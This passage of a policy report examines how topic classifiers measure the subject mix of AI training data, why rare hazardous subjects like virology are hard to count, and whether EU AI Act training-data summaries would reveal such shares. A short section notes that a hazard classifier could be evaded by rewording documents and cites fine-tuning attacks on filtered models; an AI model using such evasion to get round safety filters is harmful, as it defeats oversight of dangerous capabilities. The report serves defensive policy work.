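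They then used Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, to pick the best topic for each of 100,000 web pages. Running this model on a whole web archive would have been extremely expensive, so they trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate its choices. They first trained the classifier on a million labels from a cheaper model. They ran it on 200 billion tokens of cleaned web pages, then measured how the topic shares changed under two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu favours pages that a model rates as educational. DCLM favours pages that resemble a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives the shares of the eleven largest topics, in percent.

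| Topic | All cleaned pages | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Education and jobs | 5.5 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
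| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |

Of the other thirteen topics, food (3.6%), travel (3.3%), crime and law (3.1%) and games (3.0%) are the largest. Transportation and software use each account for 2.7%. Art and design, fashion, history, software development and hardware each make up between 2% and 2.5%, followed by industry (1.7%) and adult content (1.1%).

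Science and technology makes up 4.1% of the cleaned pages, but its share rises to 15.8% after one filter and 8.4% after the other, even though neither filter sorts pages by subject. A developer that only wanted better text would therefore have changed its subject shares substantially, so a share measured before quality filtering is a poor guide to what the model learned from.

### How accurate the labels are

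Wettig and colleagues tested the small classifier on the 86% of pages where the large model was at least 75% confident of its choice. The two models agreed on 93.5% of these pages, and on 87.1% for the topic with the lowest agreement. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with human experts. Even the large model's own choices on these pages matched only 98% of the time when the researchers shuffled the order of the topics and examples in its instructions.

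Ai2 replaced this classifier with a simpler one, built with a tool called fastText, to label its much larger pool faster. On 20,000 test pages, the new classifier assigned the same topic as the large model 76.2% of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with 93.5%, because the earlier test left out pages the large model had labeled with low confidence.

Two measures help explain what such errors do to a reported share. Recall is the fraction of pages on a topic that the classifier finds, and precision is the fraction of pages it assigns to the topic that belong there. Together they determine how far the measured share is from the true one:

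measured share ÷ true share = recall ÷ precision

For science, the simpler classifier has a recall of 69.3% and a precision of 66.5%. It misses almost a third of the science pages, and a third of the pages it labels as science are about something else. These errors nearly cancel, so the measured science share is only about 4% too high. The software development share is 27% too high, and the adult content share is 36% too low. Shares of broad topics can therefore be roughly right even when many individual labels are wrong, but only if the two kinds of error are similar in number.

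### Broad labels and hazardous subjects

Wettig and colleagues define science and technology as covering physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, statistics and engineering. They put medicine and veterinary science under health, and chemicals under industry. A paper on a dangerous virus could fall under science or health. The definitions do not mention computer security, which a labeller might put under software, software development or crime.

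Even if all virology text were labeled science, a tenfold increase in it would barely change the science share. If a developer raised virology from 0.05% to 0.5% of a corpus that was 4.1% science, and cut other subjects to make room, the science share would rise to about 4.6%. The FineWeb-Edu filter alone raised it to 15.8%. A high science share would most likely mean that the developer wanted better exam scores, as Ai2 did.

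WebOrganizer also labels each page by format, such as academic writing, tutorial or news article. Combining the 24 formats with the 24 topics gives 576 categories, which would separate research papers on science from news about it but would still put algebra and virology papers in the same category.

Another limit is that each page gets only one label, for its most prominent topic. A long review article with one chapter on making a virus more transmissible would be labelled with the topic of its other chapters. Long documents are common in Olmo 3's data, which has 22.3 million academic PDFs of more than 8,000 tokens each. Wettig and colleagues suggest splitting science into disciplines and allowing several labels per page. Labelling individual tokens, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine, would be even finer-grained.

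### What finer labels would cost

Much finer classifications of science exist. *SCALE* (2026) extends an existing catalogue of research subjects to 26 fields, 252 subfields, 4,516 topics and 113,892 concepts, and its classification system has labelled nearly two million papers published by MDPI. But a language model wrote the concept descriptions, and the catalogue covers academic papers rather than web pages. A subject such as virology also includes much harmless work on vaccines and diagnosis.

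*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the test of weapons-related knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues used, and its categories are closer to what a regulator needs. The biology questions include dual-use virology, reverse genetics and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The chemistry questions cover synthesis, purification and procurement, and the computer security questions cover finding and exploiting software weaknesses. These categories were made for test questions, so someone would still have to write rules for applying them to documents.

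Computing time is probably a small part of the cost. Ettinger and colleagues paid about $11,300 for the first cleaning pass over 252.6 billion documents, which included running simple quality classifiers. Good examples for training a classifier are harder to get. Ai2 was able to use commercial models to label more than 500,000 extra pages by topic because a language model can tell sports from cooking, but it takes an expert to decide whether a methods section gives real help to someone making a weapon. Hazardous examples are also rare. If one page in 10,000 is hazardous, finding 1,000 examples by random sampling means checking about 10 million pages.

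Neither Wettig and colleagues nor Ettinger and colleagues give a share for any hazardous subject, and one can't be calculated from their topics. The nearest published figures come from O'Brien and colleagues, whose lightest filter removed 0.94% of main-stage documents and whose strictest removed 8.42%. If two developers with identical data reported these two figures as their shares of hazardous biology, a regulator would think one model had been trained on about nine times as much of it as the other.

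### Why rare subjects are hard to count

The problem is much worse for rare subjects than for topics such as science or health. Suppose 0.01% of a corpus is hazardous. A classifier catches 90% of the hazardous text and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, which would be very good performance on web text. The share it reports is:

reported share = 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1% × 99.99% ≈ 0.11%

The reported share is eleven times the true share, and about 92% of the flagged text is harmless. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, the classifier would flag about 6.5 billion tokens, of which about 0.5 billion would be hazardous. There is so much harmless text that even a tiny error rate on it produces more false positives than true positives.

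A second developer's classifier might also catch 90% of hazardous text but wrongly flag only 0.01% of the rest. The table shows what each developer would report for the same data.

| True share | Reported with 0.1% false alarms | Reported with 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 0.010% |
| 0.01% | 0.109% | 0.019% |
| 0.02% | 0.118% | 0.028% |
| 0.1% | 0.190% | 0.100% |
| 1% | 0.999% | 0.910% |

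With a true share of 0.01%, the first developer reports almost six times as much as the second, though both report honestly on identical data. Removing every hazardous document would lower the first developer's figure only from 0.109% to 0.100%, and doubling the hazardous text would raise it by less than a tenth. At a true share of 1%, the two classifiers nearly agree. The reported figure is therefore useful for a model like the hypothetical Model B, with 20% virology, but not at low shares, where the filtering experiments suggest that small differences matter most.

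If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

But this correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If the real rate were 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the corrected share would be 0.021%, about twice the true share. Measuring a 0.1% rate to within about a tenth takes around 100,000 reliably labeled harmless documents. A random test set of 20,000 pages, like the one Ai2 used, would yield about 20 false alarms and contain only two hazardous pages, too few to measure either the false alarm rate or the detection rate well.

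Having experts read a random sample of the flagged documents is cheaper. In the example, about 83 of every 1,000 would be hazardous. Multiplying the reported share by that fraction and dividing by the classifier's recall gives an estimate between about 0.008% and 0.012%, which is close enough for a regulator. The recall must be measured on a separate set of documents already known to be hazardous, because the flagged sample excludes the documents the classifier missed.

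### A common measuring standard

Different developers' figures would be comparable only if they used the same classifier, the same cut-off and the same written definitions of each subject. Without shared definitions, developers could divide their data in ways that do not match at all. *DAiSy* (2026), a method for choosing training data, automatically sorts a web dataset into 16 groups of similar documents. When Wettig and colleagues tried the same approach with 24 groups, the groups had no natural descriptions and only partly matched their 24 topics, with an overlap of about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator would learn very little from the sizes of such groups.

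A common classifier would still make different errors on different data. O'Brien and colleagues sampled the documents their filters had removed. Those from scientific papers were often about biomedicine, public health and virology, while most of those from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were probably harmless. The classifier also did poorly on translation exercises, because it had been trained only on English. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure its accuracy on the training data itself, because labelling enough of it was too difficult. Even with a common classifier, a developer with a lot of forum posts or foreign-language text would report too much hazardous biology.

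An audit set should therefore have two parts. One would be a fixed collection of hazardous documents, which a public body keeps secret so that nobody can tune a classifier to it. The other would be a fresh sample of documents that the classifier flagged in the developer's own data, which experts would check.

Open corpora could help calibrate the standard. Ai2 has released a smaller sample of the pretraining mix, with 157 billion tokens in 104 million documents. If 0.01% of those documents were hazardous, the sample would hold about 10,000 of them, enough for a serious test. Ai2's *Organize the Web* page offers the 200-billion-token corpus with token counts, topic labels and a warning that some labels may be wrong. A standards body could publish its classifier's result on one of these corpora and repeat the measurement with each new version, so that figures from different years remain comparable.

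Developers would also find it easier to accept a rule that required only the shares of hazardous subjects, because a full list of topic shares has commercial value. Wettig and colleagues raised a small model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 53.7% by changing the topic shares, using a mixture that was about a quarter science. Disclosing the virology share alone would reveal much less about how a developer mixes its training data than disclosing all 24 shares.

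The classifier would also need protection, because it would save an attacker much of the work of finding hazardous documents in a web archive. A developer with unlimited access could also reword documents until the classifier stopped flagging them. As a compromise, a public institute could keep the classifier and let developers run a sealed copy on their own computers a limited number of times.

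## The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act already requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission published the AI Office's template for the summary in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the requirement took effect.

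The form does not require providers to report what share of their training data covers each subject, so a provider can complete every field honestly without revealing that a model was trained heavily on virology. If the form required those shares, the public would learn much of what compute thresholds leave out.

### Whom the summary is meant to help

EU laws open with recitals, numbered notes that guide how courts read the articles. According to Recital 107 of the AI Act, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the template must take trade secrets into account.

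In its notice, the European Commission lists several groups that could benefit from the summary. Copyright holders can learn whether a developer probably used their work. People whose personal data was used in training can find the relevant information in one place. Companies that build products on a model can judge whether its data is varied enough to avoid discrimination and to respect different languages and cultures. Researchers can evaluate a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". Users and rival companies can see whether a developer trained one model on the outputs of another.

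The research purpose is the only one that could easily extend to dangerous capability, and the Commission does not connect it with weapons, biology or computer security. The Commission also requires providers to give specific details only where people need them to exercise a right under EU law. Someone who wanted the form to include the share of training data about virology would have to argue that researchers need that figure to exercise their freedom of science. The reference to risks and harms supports that argument. But it would probably fail, because the Commission also wants to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential, and the share of data on a subject reveals part of that.

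The summary covers all data used in every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not the data is protected by copyright. However, the provider reports one total for all stages. The summary excludes documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

### Size ranges and types of content

In the first part of the form, the provider identifies itself, the model and any earlier model it modified. It then ticks a size range for each modality, or kind of data, such as text or images. The ranges apply to the data after cleaning and filtering.

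| Modality | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

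The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000. The hypothetical Model B, with 300 billion training tokens, falls in the same range as Ai2's Olmo 3, which was trained on about 20 times as many. Even if a provider volunteered that 20% of its text was about virology, a reader who knew only that the total fell in the middle range could not tell whether that meant 200 million tokens or 2 trillion. The instructions also don't specify whether a document used seven times in training counts once or seven times.

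The highest size range has no upper limit. In a July 2026 comparison of the summaries on a personal blog, Maynard found that six of 11 models were in the highest range and the other five were in the middle one. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro shared the highest range with an open model of 3 billion parameters. By the usual formula, training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the European threshold for systemic-risk models. The size range therefore adds little to a compute figure, and nobody could calculate the compute from it.

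Alongside the size range, the provider describes the types of content in general terms. For text, the Commission's examples are fiction and non-fiction, scientific text, press publications, legal and official documents, social media comments and source code. The narrowest of these that would include virology papers is scientific text, which also covers algebra and astronomy. None of the examples fits offensive security. The provider could in principle report each subject's share of the content in a field for "other relevant characteristics", but the Commission suggests using that field for regional or demographic features, and only where the information is readily available.

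### Sources of data

The second part of the form covers where the data came from. How much a provider must publish depends on how it obtained the data.

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Yes or no, and the modalities |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
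| Web pages the provider crawled itself | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the most important internet domain names |
| User data | Yes or no, the products that collected it, and the modalities |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, the modalities, and the models that generated it |
| Anything else | A description in prose |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same modality that the provider used. For a developer with a lot of public text, 3% is a high threshold. If all of Model A's 15 trillion tokens came from public datasets, the developer would have to name only those above 450 billion tokens, which is 60 times the size of Model A's entire virology text. If the six sources in Olmo 3's mixture were separate public datasets, Ai2 would have to name the web pages, academic papers and code, but not the mathematical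 web pages, which make up 2.6% of the mixture. The Commission measures each dataset whole, after filtering, so a developer can't avoid the rule by splitting a large dataset into small ones.

For licensed data, the provider ticks boxes to show whether it has licences with copyright holders and which modalities they cover. It does not have to name the publishers, the subjects or the amount of data. The Commission reasons that copyright holders already know about the licences because they are parties to them. This makes sense for a form about copyright, but a regulator or biologist who wants to know what a model has learned is not a party to the licences and may not have this information.

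The rules for synthetic data come closer to what a risk disclosure would need. A provider that trains on another model's outputs must name that model if it is on the EU market, and link to its summary if there is one. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the provider must give some information, which may include a general description of their training data. A reader could trace a distilled model back to the model whose outputs it was trained on, although the earlier model's summary would not give its training data mixture either.

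In the third part, the provider explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and describes in general terms how it removed illegal content. The Commission's main examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. Some instructions for making weapons might count as terrorist content, but virology papers are legal, so a developer that filtered them out, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would not have to mention it. This part also doesn't require developers to disclose adding more virology papers, because the Commission excludes the selection of data to make a model more capable.

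### Why the mixture is missing

The Commission deliberately left out the training mixture. Under paragraph 22 of the notice, providers do not have to disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources", only the broad size range for each modality, added up across all sources. A reader therefore cannot tell whether licensed journals made up 1% of a model's text or 90%. The Commission would presumably also resist asking for the shares of subjects, since it treated even the shares of sources as too sensitive to require. Source shares are much easier to calculate, because a developer knows the size of each dataset it loads.

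Providers may still publish more than the minimum. Most parts of the template end with an optional comment box, and another box is for further information about data processing. Without any change in the law, a developer could use either one to report the share of its training data that covers virology or to describe a filter for hazardous biology. The Commission has also said it will review the template where necessary, in light of experience and technical change.

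### A summary for a model trained on virology journals

The summary would show little about Model B's virology text, which makes up 20% of its training data. Suppose the developer licensed that text from journal publishers, repeated many papers to reach 60 billion tokens, and took the other 240 billion tokens from Common Crawl. Suppose also that the developer fills in the form accurately and in good faith.

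| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Size of text data | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Types of content | General web pages and scientific text |
| Languages | Mainly English |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with a link |
| Licences with copyright holders | Yes, for text |
| Other private datasets | No |
| Own crawlers | No |
| User data | No |
| Synthetic data | No |
| Other sources | No |
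| Copyright opt-outs | The developer removed pages from websites that had opted out |
| Removal of illegal content | Keyword lists and a classifier |

The word "virology" does not appear in the summary. The 60 billion tokens of virology text are covered only by the phrase "scientific text", which a developer would also use for licensed geology journals. Model A's developer would select the highest size range and might also mention scientific text, so a reader with both summaries would probably worry more about Model A, even though it trained on an eighth as much virology text.

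The result would be quite different if Model B's developer had obtained the same text in another way.

| How the developer obtained the virology text | What the summary would show |
|---|---|
| Licensed it from the publishers | "Yes" to licensed text |
| Got it from a data broker with no licence from the publishers | A general description, such as copyrighted text in English |
| Crawled the journals' websites | Probably the journals' internet domain names |
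| Downloaded it as a single public dataset | The dataset's name and a link to it, because 20% is well above 3% |
| Generated it with a model already on the market | The name of that model |

An outsider would learn a lot from a dataset's name and link, because anyone could download the dataset and count its tokens by subject, but would learn almost nothing from a tick in the licence box. As copyright disputes push developers towards licences, more specialised text may move into the part of the form with the least detail. A developer could also hide an interest in virology by licensing the journals, which would be legal.

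### What a list of internet domain names could reveal

The form requires the most detail about websites that the provider crawled itself. The provider must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. The rule covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf, so a developer that relies on Common Crawl does not have to list any domains.

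If a large provider's crawl were as varied as the sample in which Wettig and colleagues counted 14.7 million small websites, the list of its top 10% of sites would have about 1.5 million names. Software could check these against a register of specialised sites, such as virus databases or forums where people trade ways to break into computers. Researchers could also compare the lists for two versions of a model to see which sites the developer had added. Publishing the names would pose little security risk, since an attacker would learn only that a company had crawled certain public websites among many others.

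The list does not have to include the amount of text taken from each site, so researchers could estimate at most an upper limit for each one. Suppose a list names a journal publisher whose site has 1 million articles, 3% of them about virology. If the crawler collected only short web pages, each the length of an average page in Olmo 3's data, the model could have been trained on about 25 million tokens of virology. If it collected full papers, the figure would be nearly 290 million. If the developer then filtered out hazardous biology, the figure could be close to zero.

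They could infer even less from a missing name. The developer might never have visited the site, might have taken too little for it to reach the top 10%, or might have obtained the same pages from Common Crawl or under a licence. Ranking by size favours big general websites over a small archive of highly specific instructions, which is a serious weakness for a risk signal because models may learn most from the first portion of text on a subject.

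The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a site that is not on the list. This is voluntary, and it is unclear whether a biosecurity researcher would have a legitimate interest.

None of this analysis has been possible so far. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The Commission's wording may be part of the problem. The form calls for a list, but the notice describes a summary of that list "in a summarised narrative form", which a company could read as permission to write a paragraph instead.

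### Whether a narrow scientific model must file

Model B's developer would probably not have to publish a summary, because the duty applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models those are. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

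Model B's training took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the 10^23 threshold. A 7-billion-parameter model could train on about 2.4 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. If 20% of those were virology, that would be almost 480 billion tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance* used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, so they would also fall below the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is also below the threshold.

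The 10^23 FLOP figure is only a guide. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a smaller model can still count as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines do not define, and that a larger model can fall outside the category if it lacks that generality. Weather models, for example, are likely to fall outside. PPC Land describes an example in the guidelines of a model that can generate text and exceeds 10^23 FLOP but does not qualify because its developer trained it for a narrow task.

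Whether these rules cover a scientific model depends on what else it can do. A model that answers questions about viruses but can also write letters, translate and summarise news would probably need a public summary once its training passed 10^23 FLOP. A model that only predicts how a mutation changes a protein would probably not need one, however much compute its training used, because it performs one kind of task and doesn't generate ordinary language. The most specialised models are therefore the least likely to have a public summary, even though a high subject share would be the most striking fact about them. The Commission cannot fill this gap by designating such a model as posing systemic risk, because only general-purpose models can be designated.

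A specialised model built on a general one is more likely to be covered. If a company changes an existing general-purpose model enough to become the provider of a new one, it must publish a summary of the data it used for the change and name the original model. That summary would at least separate the added data from the original pretraining data. The 305 million tokens of hazardous biology that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models would fall in the lowest size range, under 1 billion tokens, and the company could still describe them as "scientific text".

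Providers that release a model under an open licence must still publish the summary, even if the model is exempt from other documentation rules.

### The first five summaries

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office had no power to enforce the duty for the first year. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) was the first systematic study of compliance. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab, and Gahntz works at Mozilla.

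In January 2026, researchers first looked for summaries from six prominent developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They did find four from smaller organisations, along with a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the EU template but did not mention the AI Act.

Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents by breaking the template into 242 metrics, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether it gave contact details. An evaluator scored each metric 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the important ones. The metrics fed into a transparency score, which combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, which combined how accessible and how understandable the document was. The researchers left out metrics that did not apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data lost no points for omitting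 details about it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document was missing whole sections. Asked whether it had trained on public data, the company wrote that it followed all relevant laws on personal information. The scores are limited because one evaluator graded each document and a second checked the grades with the first, so no document got two independent scores. The evaluators also saw only the published documents and could not compare them with the training data.

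Bria AI trained its model entirely on licensed data, which requires very little disclosure, and its section on private data scored 100% on both measures. Model B's developer could earn similarly high marks for the form shown above. The grades measure how well a provider completed the template. The template has no field for subject shares, so a provider earns no credit on any of the 242 metrics for disclosing them.

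According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google gave very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 before they published summaries, and Mistral had only put a short section in its technical documentation. None of these disclosures came close to the detail the template requires. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required.

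In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) suggested another explanation, that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. They pointed out that if small teams could complete the form, well-funded companies could too. This is a good argument against the claim that the work is too burdensome, but a weaker one against the claim that disclosure is too damaging commercially, because the groups that filed first were mostly open projects with less to hide from competitors or copyright holders' lawyers.

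### The requests of August 2026

The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to publish a proper summary. It sent its first formal requests for information within a month after enforcement began.

The AI Office almost certainly sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and the date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission was using its powers for the first time "this week". A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak (2026) reported for the news service MLex on 26 August that more than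 30 companies had already received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote that weekend, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions. The Commission publicly confirmed the number of companies on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

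The requests came in two sets, one on security and safety and the other on copyright and the training summaries. The first went to companies that included developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, while Borak gives that figure for both sets combined.

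The Commission has not named the recipients. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies, that Chinese firms were among the recipients and that the requests did not amount to a finding of wrongdoing.

Even if every company complies, the requests are unlikely to produce much information about hazardous subjects, because the summaries would not show what share of the training data covers each subject. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether the provider trained on particular works. It can separately demand fuller technical documentation in confidence.

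### Summaries published since enforcement began

Enforcement seems to have prompted companies to publish summaries. Maynard counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers in July 2026, among them Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, though AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) describes a version from late June.

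On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. By 2 December, its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. All six developers that had published nothing in January now have at least one summary listed. Their grades are mostly poor, as this selection from the tracker shows.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
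|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus v1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Chinese developers may have responded to the August requests. Before the requests, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The December tracker also includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. It has no entries for Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi or Moonshot, even among the missing models, so the count of 46 is probably too low.

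OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, shows how a leading developer fills in the form. OpenAI ticked the highest range for all four modalities. It described the text as general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code and other text. The only dataset it named was Common Crawl, which releases new versions regularly, and it did not say which version it used. If it had, outsiders could have measured the share of each subject in the raw pages, as Wettig and colleagues did for another web collection. They still could not have measured those shares in the portion that OpenAI kept.

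For licensed data, OpenAI added a box marked "other" instead of ticking "yes" or "no", and explained that it enters into broad partnerships, which may include access to private archives. It described its other private datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Instead of listing internet domain names, it gave categories such as academic, research and patent repositories, legal and government resources, and document-sharing services. The first category could include a virology archive or a collection of engineering patents.

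Two other entries concern specialised knowledge. OpenAI used internal and third-party models to generate data for subjects, languages and tasks where specialised training data is scarce, and it hired experienced professionals to create examples of real work. Such data could raise a model's ability in a narrow field with few tokens, but the summary does not identify the fields. OpenAI also stated several times that it filtered data for "safety", without saying what the filters removed.

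The summary applies to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission lets one summary cover several versions if their summaries would be identical. But when a provider trains a released model on additional data that changes the summary, the Commission requires an update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. If OpenAI added a small amount of specialised text to a later version, the size range and general descriptions might not change.

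The lab could not find summaries for some other OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Luna has one, but GPT-5.6 Sol does not. Sol might not need a separate summary if it builds on Luna, but the lab thinks that models this capable should each have their own. The lab also found no summary for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology out of that model's training data, but even a complete summary would not have to mention the filter.

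## What EU regulators can learn in confidence

The AI Act also requires each provider to keep technical documentation on its model that is more detailed than the public summary. The AI Office can demand this documentation, but the provider does not have to publish it. Annex XI of the Act lists what it must contain, including the data's type and provenance, how the provider cleaned and filtered it, the number of data points, and their scope and main characteristics. The provider must also explain how it obtained and selected the data and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. Annex XI requires much more detail on quantity than the public summary does, but it does not mention the share of data on any subject.

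### Who sees which field

Most providers will probably meet these requirements through the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for showing compliance with the Act. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Oliver and Bommasani (2025), who chaired the working group on transparency, present a Model Documentation Form that turns Annex XI's requirements into fields to fill in. The form is meant for the AI Office, national authorities, and downstream companies that build the model into their own products.

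| Data field | What the provider enters | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Ticks for text, images, audio or video | All three |
| Provenance | Ticks for kinds of source, such as web crawling or user data | All three |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | About 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | AI Office, national authorities |
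| Scope and main characteristics | About 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Curation | About 300 words | All three |
| Detection of unsuitable sources | About 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Detection of biases | About 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |

Downstream companies receive the fields meant for them without asking, in line with Annex XII, which lists what providers must give them. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days.

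The AI Office and national authorities receive a provider's confidential training-data documentation only after the AI Office requests it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. The AI Office therefore has no collection of completed forms to search for unusual models. A compute threshold works as a first filter because providers must notify the Commission when a model crosses it, whereas regulators receive training-data documentation only if there is already a reason to look at the model.

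### Exact totals, vague subjects

The form's biggest improvement on the public summary is its token count. Model B's developer would tick a range of 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens in the public summary, but would have to give the AI Office a figure of 3.0 × 10^11. The AI Office also gets the number of parameters and the training compute to two significant figures, which would let it estimate how much text the developer repeated. Suppose the developer had only 15 billion tokens of virology papers and used each one four times, so that the dataset held 255 billion distinct tokens. The parameters and compute would imply that the model processed about 300 billion. If the developer reported the number of distinct tokens, the gap would suggest that roughly 50 billion were repeats, but the AI Office could not tell which documents they came from.

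The subject of the text belongs under "scope and main characteristics", where the form suggests describing the data by domain, such as healthcare, science or law, but does not require proportions. Model B's developer could accurately write that the data consists of English web pages and scientific literature, without having to add that a fifth of the tokens concern virology. The AI Office would know the total number of tokens almost exactly but could not work out from the form how many concern virology.

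A developer that had filtered out hazardous biology data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, could describe its method in either of two other fields. One covers curation, and the other covers sources unsuitable for the model's intended uses. The examples given for the second are illegal content, intimate images shared without consent and unlawfully processed personal data, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive. Neither field requires the developer to state how much it removed or how much remained.

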